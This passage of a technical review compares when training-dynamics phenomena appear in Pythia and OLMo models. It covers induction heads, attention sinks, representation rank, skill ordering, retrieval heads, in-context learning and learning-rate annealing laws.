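To detect these heads, researchers give the model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. The prefix-matching score is the average attention that a head pays, from each token in the second copy, to the token that followed the same token in the first copy. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, tracked the best score in GPT-2 models of 50M to 350M parameters, each trained on 1 billion tokens with a different batch size or sequence length, and in six Pythia models. They fitted three straight segments to each curve and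 took the first bend as the onset. With B sequences per batch and C tokens per sequence, their rule is

onset in steps = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62).

Multiplying the onset in steps by B × C gives the onset in tokens, e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38. With larger batches and longer sequences, the onset therefore comes after fewer steps but more tokens. Model size made no significant difference. Across the 35 models, the fitted and observed onsets in tokens correlated at 0.986.

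For Pythia, B is 1,024 and C is 2,048, so the rule gives step 391, or 0.82 billion tokens. The table shows the results for the other recipes.

| Model | Sequences per batch | Sequence length | Onset, steps | Onset, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, all sizes | 1,024 | 2,048 | 391 | 0.82B |
| OLMo 2 1B | 512 | 4,096 | 329 | 0.69B |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1,024 | 4,096 | 254 | 1.07B |
| OLMo 2 13B, 32B | 2,048 | 4,096 | 197 | 1.65B |
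| Olmo 3 7B | 512 | 8,192 | 214 | 0.90B |
| Olmo 3 32B | 1,024 | 8,192 | 165 | 1.39B |

If the rule holds, the onset comes after a similar number of tokens in different training recipes. It differs by 30% between Pythia-6.9B and OLMo 2 7B, although the OLMo 2 run is 13 times as long.

Six of the 35 models used to fit the rule are Pythia models, so the Pythia figure is partly a fit rather than a prediction. It agrees with other evidence, though. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a second version of the rule to how accurately models complete the repeated sequence, and that version gives 0.95 billion tokens for Pythia. Armeni and colleagues found that verbatim retrieval began at about 1 billion tokens.

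The OLMo figures are extrapolations. The rule was fitted to batches of at most 2.1 million tokens, while every OLMo model in the table except the 1B used 4.2 to 8.4 million. The rule also has no term for the learning rate or the length of warmup. Increasing the batch size seems to have less effect when batches are already large: when Aoyama and colleagues went from 128 to 512 sequences, the onset came only about 16% earlier in steps, while the rule implies 40%. The estimated onsets for the 13B and 32B models are therefore probably somewhat too early. Refitting the rule on six of the configurations with three random seeds each moves the estimate for OLMo 2 7B from 1.07 to 0.91 billion tokens, which gives an idea of the statistical uncertainty.

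There is also reason to expect induction heads in any large run on natural text. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on generated text, controlling how often a token recurred and how reliably the same token followed it. Induction heads didn't form when either value was too low. Natural text has plenty of this repetition if the sequences are long enough. Models trained on sequences of 16 tokens or fewer never formed the heads, but almost every stretch of 1,024 tokens contains a repeated pair. Increasing the share of passages with repeated pairs strengthened the heads without significantly changing when they appeared, so replacing the Pile with web pages should have little effect on when they form.

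*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) dates the formation of the induction circuit in the July 2024 version of OLMo 1B to 23 billion tokens, whereas the rule gives less than 1 billion for a run with that batch size. Xu also checked OLMo 1B at 2 and 10 billion tokens. The study screened every attention head at about ten checkpoints in each of three models with roughly 1 billion active parameters: Pythia-1B, OLMo 1B, and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters on each token.

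Much of this gap could come from the difference in measures. Xu's threshold requires a head to attend to the correct position at least 50 times as strongly as to others, while the rule marks when the score starts to climb. There may also be a real delay in OLMo 1B. Telling these explanations apart requires applying both measures to the same checkpoints. Until someone does, the onset in OLMo models is uncertain by a factor of more than ten.

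### Attention sinks

Xu also tracked attention sinks, which are heads that give most of their attention to the first token of the text whatever it contains. In the two OLMo models, sinks formed much later than induction heads, although researchers have sometimes treated the two as parts of one early transition in how attention works. In OLMo 1B, more than half of the heads were acting as sinks by the checkpoint at 264 billion tokens, 11 times the token count for induction. In OLMoE, more than half were by 419 billion tokens, 21 times the 20 billion for induction.

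The checkpoints are sparse, so these ratios are rough. The next table gives the share of heads that act as sinks, from Xu's counts for each layer.

| Model | Tokens | Share of run | Heads acting as sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 1.1B | 0.4% | 0% |
| Pythia-1B | 6.3B | 2% | 11% |
| Pythia-1B | 21B | 7% | 30% |
| Pythia-1B | 300B | 100% | 58% |
| OLMo 1B | 52B | 1.7% | 0% |
| OLMo 1B | 117B | 4% | 7% |
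| OLMo 1B | 264B | 9% | 70% |
| OLMo 1B | 3,048B | 100% | 81% |

OLMo 1B and OLMoE both crossed the induction threshold before the halfway mark, but the size of the gap is uncertain. OLMo 1B crossed the threshold between 10 and 23 billion tokens and passed the halfway mark between 117 and 264 billion, so the ratio could be anywhere from 5 to 26. OLMoE had crossed the threshold by its first public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, but induction may have formed long before that, so its ratio could be much higher than 21.

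Sinks are also the clearest example of a stage that occurs at different times in different models. Pythia-1B had turned 30% of its heads into sinks by 21 billion tokens, while OLMo 1B had none at 52 billion, a difference that sparse sampling can't explain. The timings are closer when measured as a share of the run completed, but this may be a coincidence, because the learning rate barely changes in the first tenth of a cosine schedule. Sinks formed gradually in Pythia and abruptly in OLMo 1B, which Xu attributes to the training data. The paper lists this data as the Pile for Pythia and DCLM, a filtered web corpus, for both OLMo models. But sinks also formed gradually in OLMoE, which is some evidence that data isn't the whole explanation. Pythia and OLMo also differ in tokenizer, sequence length and details of architecture.

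Some features were the same in all three models. No head in the first two layers became a sink at any checkpoint, and sinks appeared first in the middle of the network. The membership of the induction circuit also changed, as did some of the heads in Pythia-160M's circuits. Of the heads that were in the induction circuit either early or at the end, only about a third were in it at both times. Some of the early induction heads had turned into sinks.

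### The spread of the representations

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, compared Pythia with OLMo 2 directly. Instead of following particular heads, they measured how many directions a model uses to represent text. They ran web passages through each checkpoint and collected the last layer's vector for the final token of each passage. If pᵢ is the share of the total variance along the i-th principal direction, the effective rank is

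effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

When the variance is spread equally over k directions, the effective rank is k. If two directions hold 90% and 10% of the variance, the effective rank is about 1.4, because the second direction adds little.

Li and colleagues found that the effective rank falls, rises and falls again, while the loss falls almost steadily. During warmup, the vectors collapse onto a few directions, and the models produce repetitive text that has little to do with the prompt. The rank then grows two- to threefold in what they call the entropy-seeking phase. In the compression-seeking phase that follows, variance concentrates in the leading directions again. This sequence appeared in Pythia from 160M to 12B and in OLMo 2 1B and 7B, and it held across layers and text samples.

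They linked the phases to behaviour in Pythia models of 1B and above. While the rank expanded, the models' answers to trivia questions increasingly matched the statistics of short sequences in the training data. This agreement peaked late in the expansion, and trivia accuracy improved mainly during the compression. That fits the n-gram results, though these are correlations over a handful of training runs.

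Pythia and OLMo 2 are also alike in that their weaker directions still matter despite compression. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten strongest directions, accuracy on the SciQ science questions fell from 90% to 20% in Pythia-6.9B and from 97% to 16% in OLMo 2 7B. Removing only those ten barely changed accuracy in either model.

The shape of the curve carries over. In both families, the initial collapse happens while the learning rate is rising, so it may depend more on the length of warmup than on the number of tokens. Li and colleagues argue from simplified models that the later phases arise when a network with far fewer dimensions than vocabulary entries learns from text with very uneven word frequencies. Both conditions hold for every model in the comparison, which would explain why the phases recur.

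Li and colleagues also remark that further phases of expansion and compression could appear with more training, as in the later part of OLMo 2 7B's run of about 4 trillion tokens. Pythia's runs end at 300 billion tokens, which would be too early to show them. The remark is based on one model's curve, so establishing a repeating cycle would require other long runs.

### Word forms and word meanings

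*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares when Pythia and Olmo 3 models learn to prefer the grammatically correct form of a word. For instance, "books." should be more probable than "book." after "I love". The full stop ensures that the singular isn't the start of a longer phrase. The study uses 27 checkpoints for each Pythia size and the checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, aligned by number of training tokens, and reports similar results for GPT-2 and OLMo 2.

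In Pythia, the probability of the correct forms starts to rise before about 100 million tokens and levels off between 1 and 10 billion. In Olmo 3, it levels off between 10 and 100 billion. In both, the correct form ends up 30 to 35 times as likely as the incorrect one. No public Olmo 3 checkpoint is early enough to show the start of the rise. The token ranges are wide, so the probability could level off at nearly the same point in both models or after up to a hundred times as many tokens in Olmo 3.

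Shirin Abkenar and colleagues used a second measure of word meaning, the similarity between a word's vector at each checkpoint and its vector at the end of training. This similarity levels off after 100 billion tokens in Pythia and at about 2 trillion in Olmo 3. They conclude that models acquire word forms before word meanings.

The order is the same in both families, but the late dates for meaning probably reflect the training schedule more than meaning itself. Similarity to the final checkpoint necessarily peaks at the end of the run, and how quickly it rises depends on how much the weights are still changing. Both dates fall about a third of the way through main pretraining, when the learning rate is at 78% of its peak in Pythia and 69% in Olmo 3. The same model's vectors would probably have settled sooner under a shorter schedule.

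They also asked the models to pick the three most different words from a list of ten. On one example list, the probability of the best answer clearly rose in Olmo 3 but not in Pythia-70M or Pythia-12B, and they attribute the rise to the larger amount of training text. But across 16 lists, both families gave the ten most varied triplets about as much probability as expected by chance, so the example is weak evidence for a new ability.

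### The order in which skills appear

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, made the broadest comparison of Pythia with the OLMo models. They tested models on 91 tasks, each with solved examples in the prompt, and counted only exact answers as correct. The 53 simple tasks include copying a string, forming a plural, naming a capital city and translating a word. The other 38 chain simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". The models were OLMo 2 1B, 7B and 13B, Olmo 3 7B, four sizes of Pythia, and Amber and Crystal, two 7B models from the LLM360 project. They count nine models in the text, but their main results table has ten. They followed each model's training for up to 1 trillion tokens.

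The onset of a task is the first checkpoint at which accuracy exceeds 80%. Each model's tasks were ranked by onset, and the rankings were compared using Spearman's ρ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The comparison uses only the order of the tasks, so it doesn't depend on how the runs are aligned. Over all 45 pairs of models, ρ averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying comes first, then simple text operations and reference resolution, then changes of word form, then translation and factual knowledge. Multi-step arithmetic comes late.

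| | OLMo 2 1B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| OLMo 2 1B | – | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Model size seems to matter at least as much as the recipe. OLMo 2 1B's order is closer to that of Pythia-1.4B than to that of OLMo 2 7B or 13B, even though Pythia-1.4B was trained on different data, with a different tokenizer and a much shorter schedule. A large Pythia model is a better guide to how a large OLMo model develops than a small OLMo model is.

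The agreement depends heavily on how one defines onset. Liu and colleagues also tried a relative threshold, the first checkpoint at which a model reaches 80% of its own best score on the task. The average ρ then dropped to 0.50, and between Pythia-1.4B and OLMo 2 13B it was 0.08, which is indistinguishable from no relation. They prefer the fixed threshold because a weak model can reach 80% of a very low best score early without being able to do the task. That objection is fair, but under the fixed threshold, all the tasks a model never learns tie at the end of the ranking, which raises ρ without showing anything about timing. For example, models usually scored zero throughout on a dozen composite tasks that end with spelling a word backwards. Part of the 0.81 therefore reflects agreement about which tasks are hard. This may also be why small models resemble each other, since they fail many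 of the same tasks.

In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than either of its components, as expected. In 19 cases it emerged before one component, and in 3 it emerged before both. All 3 involved naming the first letter of a text.

Liu and colleagues then checked whether the order is visible inside the models. For each task, they averaged the model's internal vectors over prompts that it answered correctly. They used the similarity between these averages to predict the learning curve of a held-out composite task. The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variance, with the highest values for OLMo 2 13B (84%) and Pythia-12B (81%). In both families, tasks that the model represents similarly also develop at similar times.

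The falling learning rate can't explain the shared order, because Pythia finished its schedule within the window of the study, while OLMo 2 7B was still at 91% of its peak rate after 1 trillion tokens. However, the study has almost no resolution in the part of training where most of Pythia's stages occur. The paper gives the checkpoint spacing as roughly 20 billion tokens, but about 20 checkpoints per model over 1 trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart on average. At either spacing, everything a model learns in its first 10 billion tokens is assigned the same onset.

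### Stages that fall between checkpoints

OLMo 2 7B's first public checkpoint is at 0.63 billion tokens, or step 150. Pythia has ten checkpoints by the same token count. By then, Pythia has already begun to prefer correct word forms and has probably gone through most of the n-gram phases. Induction heads are predicted to begin forming at 1.07 billion tokens, only about 100 OLMo 2 steps later. A researcher who finds these heads in the next checkpoint can conclude that they formed between the two checkpoints, but can't tell whether they formed suddenly.

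Sparse checkpoints make it harder to date the onset of a lasting ability, but they can miss a temporary stage entirely. If a measurement rises and falls back between two checkpoints, as the correlation with bigrams does, neither checkpoint will show the change. The absence of an early stage from OLMo 2 7B's checkpoints is therefore weak evidence that the stage did not occur.

Ai2 has separately released early checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B that close part of the gap, with one every 1,000 steps (2.1 billion tokens) from step 0 to step 36,000. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes on all 37 checkpoints to distinguish paired sentences that differ in one respect. The probes first separated morally loaded from neutral words at step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens), positive from negative sentiment at step 2,000, and correct from incorrect grammar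 at step 6,000 (12.6 billion tokens). When the moral difference depended on how words combined, as in lying to protect someone or lying to humiliate them, the probes first detected it at about step 5,000. In many other releases, probes would already detect all four distinctions at the first regular checkpoint.

By step 4,000, the basic moral probe was about 95% accurate, and its accuracy barely changed afterwards. Reblitz-Richardson therefore added a second measure, fragility, which is the amount of random noise in the activations that makes the probe fail. Uncorrected fragility kept changing after step 4,000, with late layers becoming far more robust than early ones. Much of this was an effect of scale, because activations are about eight times as large in late layers, so the same noise disturbs them less. Correcting for scale reduced the ratio between late and early layers from between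 7 and 15 to about 2, and removed most of the change after step 4,000. Reblitz-Richardson considers uncorrected comparisons within one layer still valid. That is reasonable for two models at the same stage, but less so across training, because a layer's activations can also grow between checkpoints.

Two token totals in the fragility paper are wrong, or at least inconsistent with the training records. The paper gives about 10 trillion tokens for Olmo 3 7B at step 1,413,814, but at 4,194,304 tokens per step the total is 5.93 trillion, which matches the length of main pretraining in Ai2's report. The paper also gives about 2.2 trillion tokens for the finished OLMo 2 1B, which Ai2 trained on about 4 trillion. Its figure of about 76 billion tokens for the early OLMo 2 1B checkpoints is correct, since 36,000 steps of 2,097,152 tokens make 75.5 billion, and the onsets at 1B are unaffected. Plotting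 the Olmo 3 results against tokens requires recalculating the token counts from the steps.

Even the early OLMo 2 1B checkpoints miss the predicted onset of induction heads at step 329, because none were saved between step 0 and step 1,000. They do cover the range from 2 to 23 billion tokens where Xu's measurements and the rule of Aoyama and colleagues disagree. If the prefix-matching score is already high at step 1,000, the late onset date for the older OLMo 1B is probably due to the stricter threshold.

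## Changes seen after Pythia's 300 billion tokens

Pythia's training ends at 300 billion tokens, less than 10% of the way through OLMo 2 7B's main pretraining. Researchers have reported both sudden and gradual changes after that point, but nearly all the evidence comes from one run per model size. The most striking result is a tripling in the number of certain attention heads, though it is unclear how much of that increase comes from the counting method.

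### Retrieval heads

A retrieval head fetches a particular item from far back in the text when the model needs it to answer a question. Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, counted such heads by hiding a sentence with a "secret passphrase" of five random characters in a long book extract and then asking for the passphrase. At the position where the answer should begin, each head divides its attention among all the earlier tokens. A head's score is the fraction of tests in which the largest share goes to the hidden sentence, and a head that scores above 0.1 counts as a retrieval head. OLMo 2 7B has 1,024 heads.

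Bayram repeated the count at 45 stage 1 checkpoints, from 84 billion to 3,859 billion tokens. The count stays near 100 until step 480,000 (about 2,014 billion tokens), then rises to between 300 and 449.

By the cosine formula, the learning rate at that step is 2.06 × 10⁻⁴, or 69% of its peak. It falls by only about two percentage points of the peak from one checkpoint to the next, so an abrupt change in the schedule could not explain the jump. A low learning rate also seems unlikely to produce many retrieval heads on its own. If it did, Pythia-6.9B should have many of them, because it never trained at a rate above 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, but Bayram did not test Pythia.

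The rest of the training recipe, including batch size and data mix, doesn't change at 2 trillion tokens either. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) notes that Ai2 shuffled the data randomly before training. A hardware restart or a loss spike could still have disturbed the run, but this is easy to check because Ai2 has published the 7B's training logs.

The cutoff of 0.1 is a more likely source of abruptness, because many heads can cross it at once while their scores change only gradually. Bayram finds that most heads in OLMo carry some retrieval signal, so a large group may score just below the cutoff. Each test is also all-or-nothing. If a head gives 40% of its attention to the first token, as attention sinks do, and 39% to the passphrase, the test counts as a miss, but a shift of one percentage point from the first token to the passphrase would make it a hit. Plotting the average attention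 on the hidden sentence, which has no cutoff, would show whether the underlying change is sudden. Bayram recorded this average as a check on the detector, but reports the growth curve only as a count of heads.

Two other results suggest that the jump isn't a lasting new stage. The number of retrieval heads drops to 112 at step 700,000, but is between 300 and 400 at the surrounding checkpoints. After mid-training, the finished model has 81 to 95, slightly fewer than the model had at 84 billion tokens. Disabling 87 retrieval heads cuts the finished model's accuracy on the passphrase test from 100% to zero, while disabling 87 other heads chosen at random has no effect. So the finished model retrieves perfectly without most of the extra heads that appeared late in stage 1, at least on texts of up to 4,096 tokens.

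The first checkpoint, at 84 billion tokens, already has about 100 retrieval heads, so they must start forming before then. Bayram describes retrieval as forming late and abruptly, but the evidence is for late growth in the number of these heads.

Two studies of training on long documents also suggest that retrieval heads form early. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026), models of 0.6 billion parameters with standard-width heads had an average of 4 retrieval heads after 100 billion tokens. A further 8 billion tokens of training raised the average to 7, and all the original heads remained retrieval heads. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) compared the 30 strongest retrieval heads before and after the first 20 billion tokens of long-document training and found 24 in both lists. After that, the overlap between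 successive checkpoints stayed above 93%.

### In-context learning

In-context learning is learning a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the weights. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces how this ability develops in OLMo 2 1B and 7B. Each prompt contains four sentences from two classes, such as descriptions of food and praise for films. An arrow and a label such as "foo" or "bar" follow each sentence. A fifth sentence has an arrow but no label. In one version of the prompts, two labels appear twice each, while in the other, all four labels are different.

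The test separates three behaviours. A model that copies gives one of the repeated labels. A model that withholds doesn't give any label when none has repeated. A model that retrieves by class prefers the label of an example from the same class as the fifth sentence, even if that label has appeared only once. Gao and Gao measure this preference as the log-probability of the correct label minus that of a label from the other class, so a model can show it while withholding a label.

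Both models copied repeated labels at every checkpoint. The table shows how often OLMo 2 1B still gave a label when all four were different.

| Tokens | 21B | 105B | 315B | 839B | 1.9T | 4T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that received a label | 63% | 73% | 60% | 13% | 3% | 17% |

The drop from 18 prompts to 4 between 315 and 839 billion tokens is too large to be chance, even with only 30 prompts of each kind. The approximate 95% intervals are 42–75% and 5–30%. OLMo 2 7B already withheld labels at its first tested checkpoint, at 42 billion tokens.

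The evidence for retrieval by class is weaker. By 630 billion tokens, the 7B model had begun to favor the correct label, which was on average 2.4 times as likely as the alternative. It chose correctly on 20 of 30 prompts (67%, interval 49–81%), which doesn't rule out guessing between two labels. It still favored the correct label at 3.9 trillion tokens, which makes a fluke less likely. But there were only five checkpoints for the 7B model, so the preference could have begun before 300 billion tokens. The 1B model never showed this preference.

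Gao and Gao conclude that copying comes first, then withholding, then retrieval by class. They argue that this order is necessary because a model can't hold back a copied label before it can copy. That is plausible, but neither model shows the whole sequence. The 1B never reaches the last step, and the 7B has already completed the first two when the measurements begin. The mechanism may also differ between models. Disabling the heads that detect repeated labels made the trained 1B give labels on 73% of prompts where none had repeated, up from 17%. It had the opposite effect in Qwen3-4B, the study's main model.

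Pythia-1.4B was at chance at all six checkpoints tested, so its results can't confirm or refute the order. It may be too small, since OLMo 2 1B never learned the task in 4 trillion tokens. A better test would use Pythia-6.9B or 12B and several hundred prompts instead of 30.

### Factual knowledge

Models keep learning facts throughout training, but much of the change comes early. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) tracked an earlier 7B OLMo model's factual knowledge in 12 languages, up to about 1.7 trillion training tokens. Preliminary experiments showed larger changes early on, so the study sampled checkpoints five times as densely over the first 50,000 steps, or about 210 billion tokens. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) used a closely related model and found that, for questions about people's names, the correct answer was among the model's ten most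 likely tokens fairly early but was not yet ranked first.

When a model learns a fact depends on how the question is asked. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tracked 230 facts through about 100 main pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, plus a few later ones. They tested each fact in six formats, including sentence completion, multiple choice and true-or-false judgments. In 47.9% of the 1,031 cases they could test, the model could recall a fact in one format but not in another that it had learned to handle. The figure was 50.3% for the 32B model. These failures should not happen if the model keeps each fact in one place.

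A late rise on a knowledge benchmark may therefore mean that the model has learned to answer that kind of question using facts it could already recall in another format. The dependence on format also grew during training.

Models may also become worse at learning new facts as pretraining continues. *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) took checkpoints from different stages of pretraining for the original OLMo 1B and 7B and trained them further on new knowledge. Late checkpoints acquired less of it and forgot more, and checkpoints from the middle gave the best overall results. Later checkpoints have seen more tokens and also come from a lower learning rate, so the comparison does not show which is responsible.

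*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) inserted new passages into the training of OLMo-1B and measured how quickly the benefit faded. For exact recall of passages repeated word for word, the decay constant was 0.24 at both 494 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. Forgetting was faster at the later checkpoint in only one of six combinations of passage type and test. The results at 168 billion tokens were mostly too erratic to fit, so they can't serve as a baseline within Pythia's range. The results show no sign of a late stage in memorisation, although one could easily go undetected with only two usable checkpoints.

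### Abilities that come and go

A late change can reverse within 20 billion tokens. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested whether models continue a pattern in the prompt or work out the answer. One prompt has three short arithmetic problems whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. Continuing the pattern gives 4, but the correct answer is 8. Olmo 3 32B scored 81% on this test at 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% at 2.19 trillion and 81.7% at 2.21 trillion.

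Similar swings occurred on other tests and in Apertus, another open model. In one test, the model reads about a hundred ordinary facts about a historical figure and must work out who it is. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, Olmo 3 32B named the person about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on questions that required combining the person's identity with other knowledge swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints.

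Wen and colleagues tested several ordinary explanations for the swings. Scores on ten common datasets were stable, so the models were not generally unstable. The swings remained when they measured probabilities instead of right and wrong answers, so a cutoff is unlikely to be the cause. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. Taking one training step from a checkpoint caused almost no change in behaviour, but this is weaker evidence about the optimizer because checkpoints 20 billion tokens apart are more than 2,000 steps apart.

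They propose that general solutions compete with shallow ones for limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of training may determine which prevails. The 32B model avoided the shallow solutions more often than the 7B. The 7B scored near zero on a letter-counting test throughout.

These results make it risky to infer a stage from two or three checkpoints. If researchers had saved Olmo 3 32B only at 2.19 and 2.21 trillion tokens, they would have seen arithmetic appear suddenly and might have called it a new ability. The brief drop in OLMo 2 7B's retrieval heads at step 700,000 could be a similar swing.

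### Slower and less visible changes

Other late changes are gradual. *How2Everything* (2026) tests how well models write step-by-step instructions. OLMo 2 7B's score rose from 2.6 at 193 billion tokens to 4.7 at 390 billion, 7.1 at 784 billion and 10.4 at the end of stage 1. Mid-training then more than doubled it. Between 1.6 and 2.3 trillion tokens, when the number of retrieval heads tripled, the score rose only from 7.7 to 8.4. OLMo 2 1B's score rose from 0.8 at 398 billion tokens to 1.6 at the end of stage 1.

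Some abilities develop without improving the model's answers. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) measured how many linked lines of a short program Olmo 3 7B could follow. On its own, the model followed fewer than two at each of three checkpoints. The researchers then trained a small adapter, a set of extra weights, at layer 6 and left the model's original weights unchanged. With the adapter, the model followed about 1.5 lines at 21 billion tokens, 10.2 at 84 billion and 23.7 at 336 billion. They trained the adapter the same way each time, so the improvement must come from the underlying model.

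Most of that growth falls within Pythia's range, but some comes later. An adapter at layer 12 reached 8.2 lines at 336 billion tokens and 21.5 in the final model. Some of this difference may come from mid-training.

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) reports a late change in how OLMo 2 7B represents facts about several people in a text. Early in training, the model begins to organise questions by the order in which the text mentions the people. The layers that hold this information settle only late in the nine stage 1 checkpoints, which run to 3.9 trillion tokens. Li and colleagues thought further phases of expansion and compression were possible, which would also be a late change.

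Differences in checkpoint coverage can make a late change appear where there is none. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) applied crosscoders to the output layer. In Pythia, many features were strongest between steps 16 and 128 and then faded. In OLMo 2 7B, few features did this and most peaked late, but the model has no checkpoints before step 150. When the study repeated the analysis on Pythia-1B with only checkpoints from step 256 onwards, the early peak and fade disappeared there too. However, 91% of Pythia's features then peaked at the first available checkpoint and stayed above half their peak, so the late peaks in OLMo 2 7B are still a difference between the models.

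### Four explanations for a late change

A change that occurs in OLMo 2 7B but not in Pythia-6.9B could come from OLMo 2 7B's additional training tokens, its lower learning rate late in a long run, its better data, or its greater capability at about the same size.

Ai2 shuffled one data mix and used it throughout stage 1, so better data can't explain a change within that stage. Better data could still explain a difference between Pythia and Ai2's models. A model trained on the Pile might never develop what a model trained on filtered web pages develops at 600 billion tokens.

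The drop in learning rate is unlikely to have caused the changes in in-context learning, because the rate was still near its peak. In OLMo 2 1B, it was at 99% of its peak at 315 billion tokens and 94% at 839 billion. In the 7B model, it was at 97% at 630 billion. The drop could have caused the change in the retrieval heads, since the rate was by then at 69% of its peak.

A result from a separate set of models, in *LMEnt* (2025), shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of the learning rate. Those models learned the highest share of new facts in the last 20,000 steps, when the rate was lowest. *LMEnt* concludes that learning does not follow the cosine schedule, since the rate falls throughout training while learning does not change steadily. But a low rate could still have helped at the end by making each update disturb recently learned facts less.

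More training tokens do not always make up for a smaller model. OLMo 2 1B did not learn to retrieve by class in 4 trillion tokens, while the 7B model learned to by 630 billion. Model size also mattered in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026), where the smaller OLMo 2 models did not reliably learn to compare countries by area. The paper's other comparison tasks required the 32B model.

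Capability overlaps with the other explanations, because more tokens, better data and a falling learning rate all make a model more capable. It is useful as a separate explanation if the change occurs at the same loss in every run, regardless of how the model reached that loss. Researchers could test this by comparing the finished Pythia-6.9B with the OLMo 2 7B checkpoint that has the same bits per byte on the same held-out text. If the two models behave alike, capability probably explains the change. If OLMo 2 7B already has the ability at that point, something else in its training recipe is responsible.

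### Runs that could decide between them

A single run can show that a change happened and roughly when. As with Pythia, it can't separate the effect of the token count from that of the learning rate, or show whether another random seed would give the same result.

The other OLMo 2 sizes can be used to test the explanations for the retrieval heads without any new training. These models differ in batch size, peak learning rate and schedule, so each explanation implies a different set of times for the jump. The table shows when each model would reach the same critical value as the 7B, assuming that the 7B's jump at 2.0 trillion tokens happened because some quantity reached that value.

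| Quantity, with its value in the 7B at the jump | 1B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total tokens (2.0T) | 2.0T | 2.0T | 2.0T |
| Tokens per parameter (276) | 0.4T | 3.8T | Never |
| Training steps (480,000) | 1.0T | 4.0T | 4.0T |
| Learning rate, share of peak (69%) | 2.0T | 2.0T | 2.6T |
| Learning rate, absolute (2.06 × 10⁻⁴) | 2.6T | 3.8T | 4.2T |

The 1B and 32B models together distinguish all five. The number of heads differs between sizes, so the comparison should use the timing of any jump rather than the count. If none of the other models has a jump, the jump in the 7B model is probably specific to that run or to that model size.

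If a jump does recur, two short branches from the 7B's checkpoints would directly test the learning rate's role. The first would start at 1.85 trillion tokens and hold the rate at 73% of its peak, its value at that point, until 2.2 trillion. If the heads still multiply at about 2 trillion, the jump did not need the rate to fall further. The second would start at 1 trillion tokens, cut the rate at once from 91% to 69% of its peak, and continue for 200 billion tokens. If the heads multiply during that run, lowering the rate is enough to make the jump happen earlier. A third branch, with the original schedule and the remaining data reshuffled, would test whether the particular text near step 480,000 caused the jump.

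Testing the change in withholding requires a new run from the beginning. *Train Once, Answer All* has already trained a new model with OLMo 2 1B's design on the first 210 billion of the same shuffled tokens. A similar run with a new seed would have to reach only about 840 billion tokens, a fifth of the original stage 1, with checkpoints about every 50 billion tokens after the first 300 billion. That would show whether withholding appears again at the same point, and whether it appears suddenly or over several hundred billion tokens.

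## Theory and experiments on learning-rate decay

Two copies of a model trained on the same tokens can have different losses if their learning rates differ. Researchers have separated this effect from the effect of training on more text by using formulas that predict loss under any schedule and by comparing runs with the same data but different schedules.

### The annealing scaling law

Ordinary scaling laws describe finished runs and fail for checkpoints in the middle of a run, whose learning rates still have some way to fall. Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, propose a formula for every step:

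L = L₀ + A·S₁^(−α) − C·S₂

L is the loss on held-out text, and L₀, A, C and α are positive constants that researchers fit to real loss curves. S₁ is the sum of the learning rates at all steps so far, which is roughly the total distance the weights have moved. As S₁ grows, the second term shrinks, quickly at first and then more slowly.

S₂, the annealing area, measures how far the rate has fallen and how much time the model has had to benefit. If ηᵢ is the rate at step i, then

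mᵢ = λ·mᵢ₋₁ + (ηᵢ₋₁ − ηᵢ), and S₂ = Σ mᵢ.

Each cut in the learning rate adds to m, which is multiplied by λ at every step. With λ = 0.999, the value used in the experiments, a cut affects m for about 1,000 steps and eventually adds about 1,000 times its size to S₂. At a constant rate, S₂ is zero and the formula reduces to an ordinary power law. If the rate rises again, S₂ shrinks and the predicted loss goes up.

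The memory is there because the loss lags behind the learning rate. When Tissue and colleagues lowered the rate and then raised it, the loss kept falling for a while after the rate began to rise. They suspected the optimizer, Adam, because it averages over past gradients, but changing the length of its longer average did not change the lag, and they leave the cause open. The lag makes training stages harder to date, because a kink in a measurement can appear hundreds of steps after the schedule change that produced it.

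### Two schedules at 300 billion tokens

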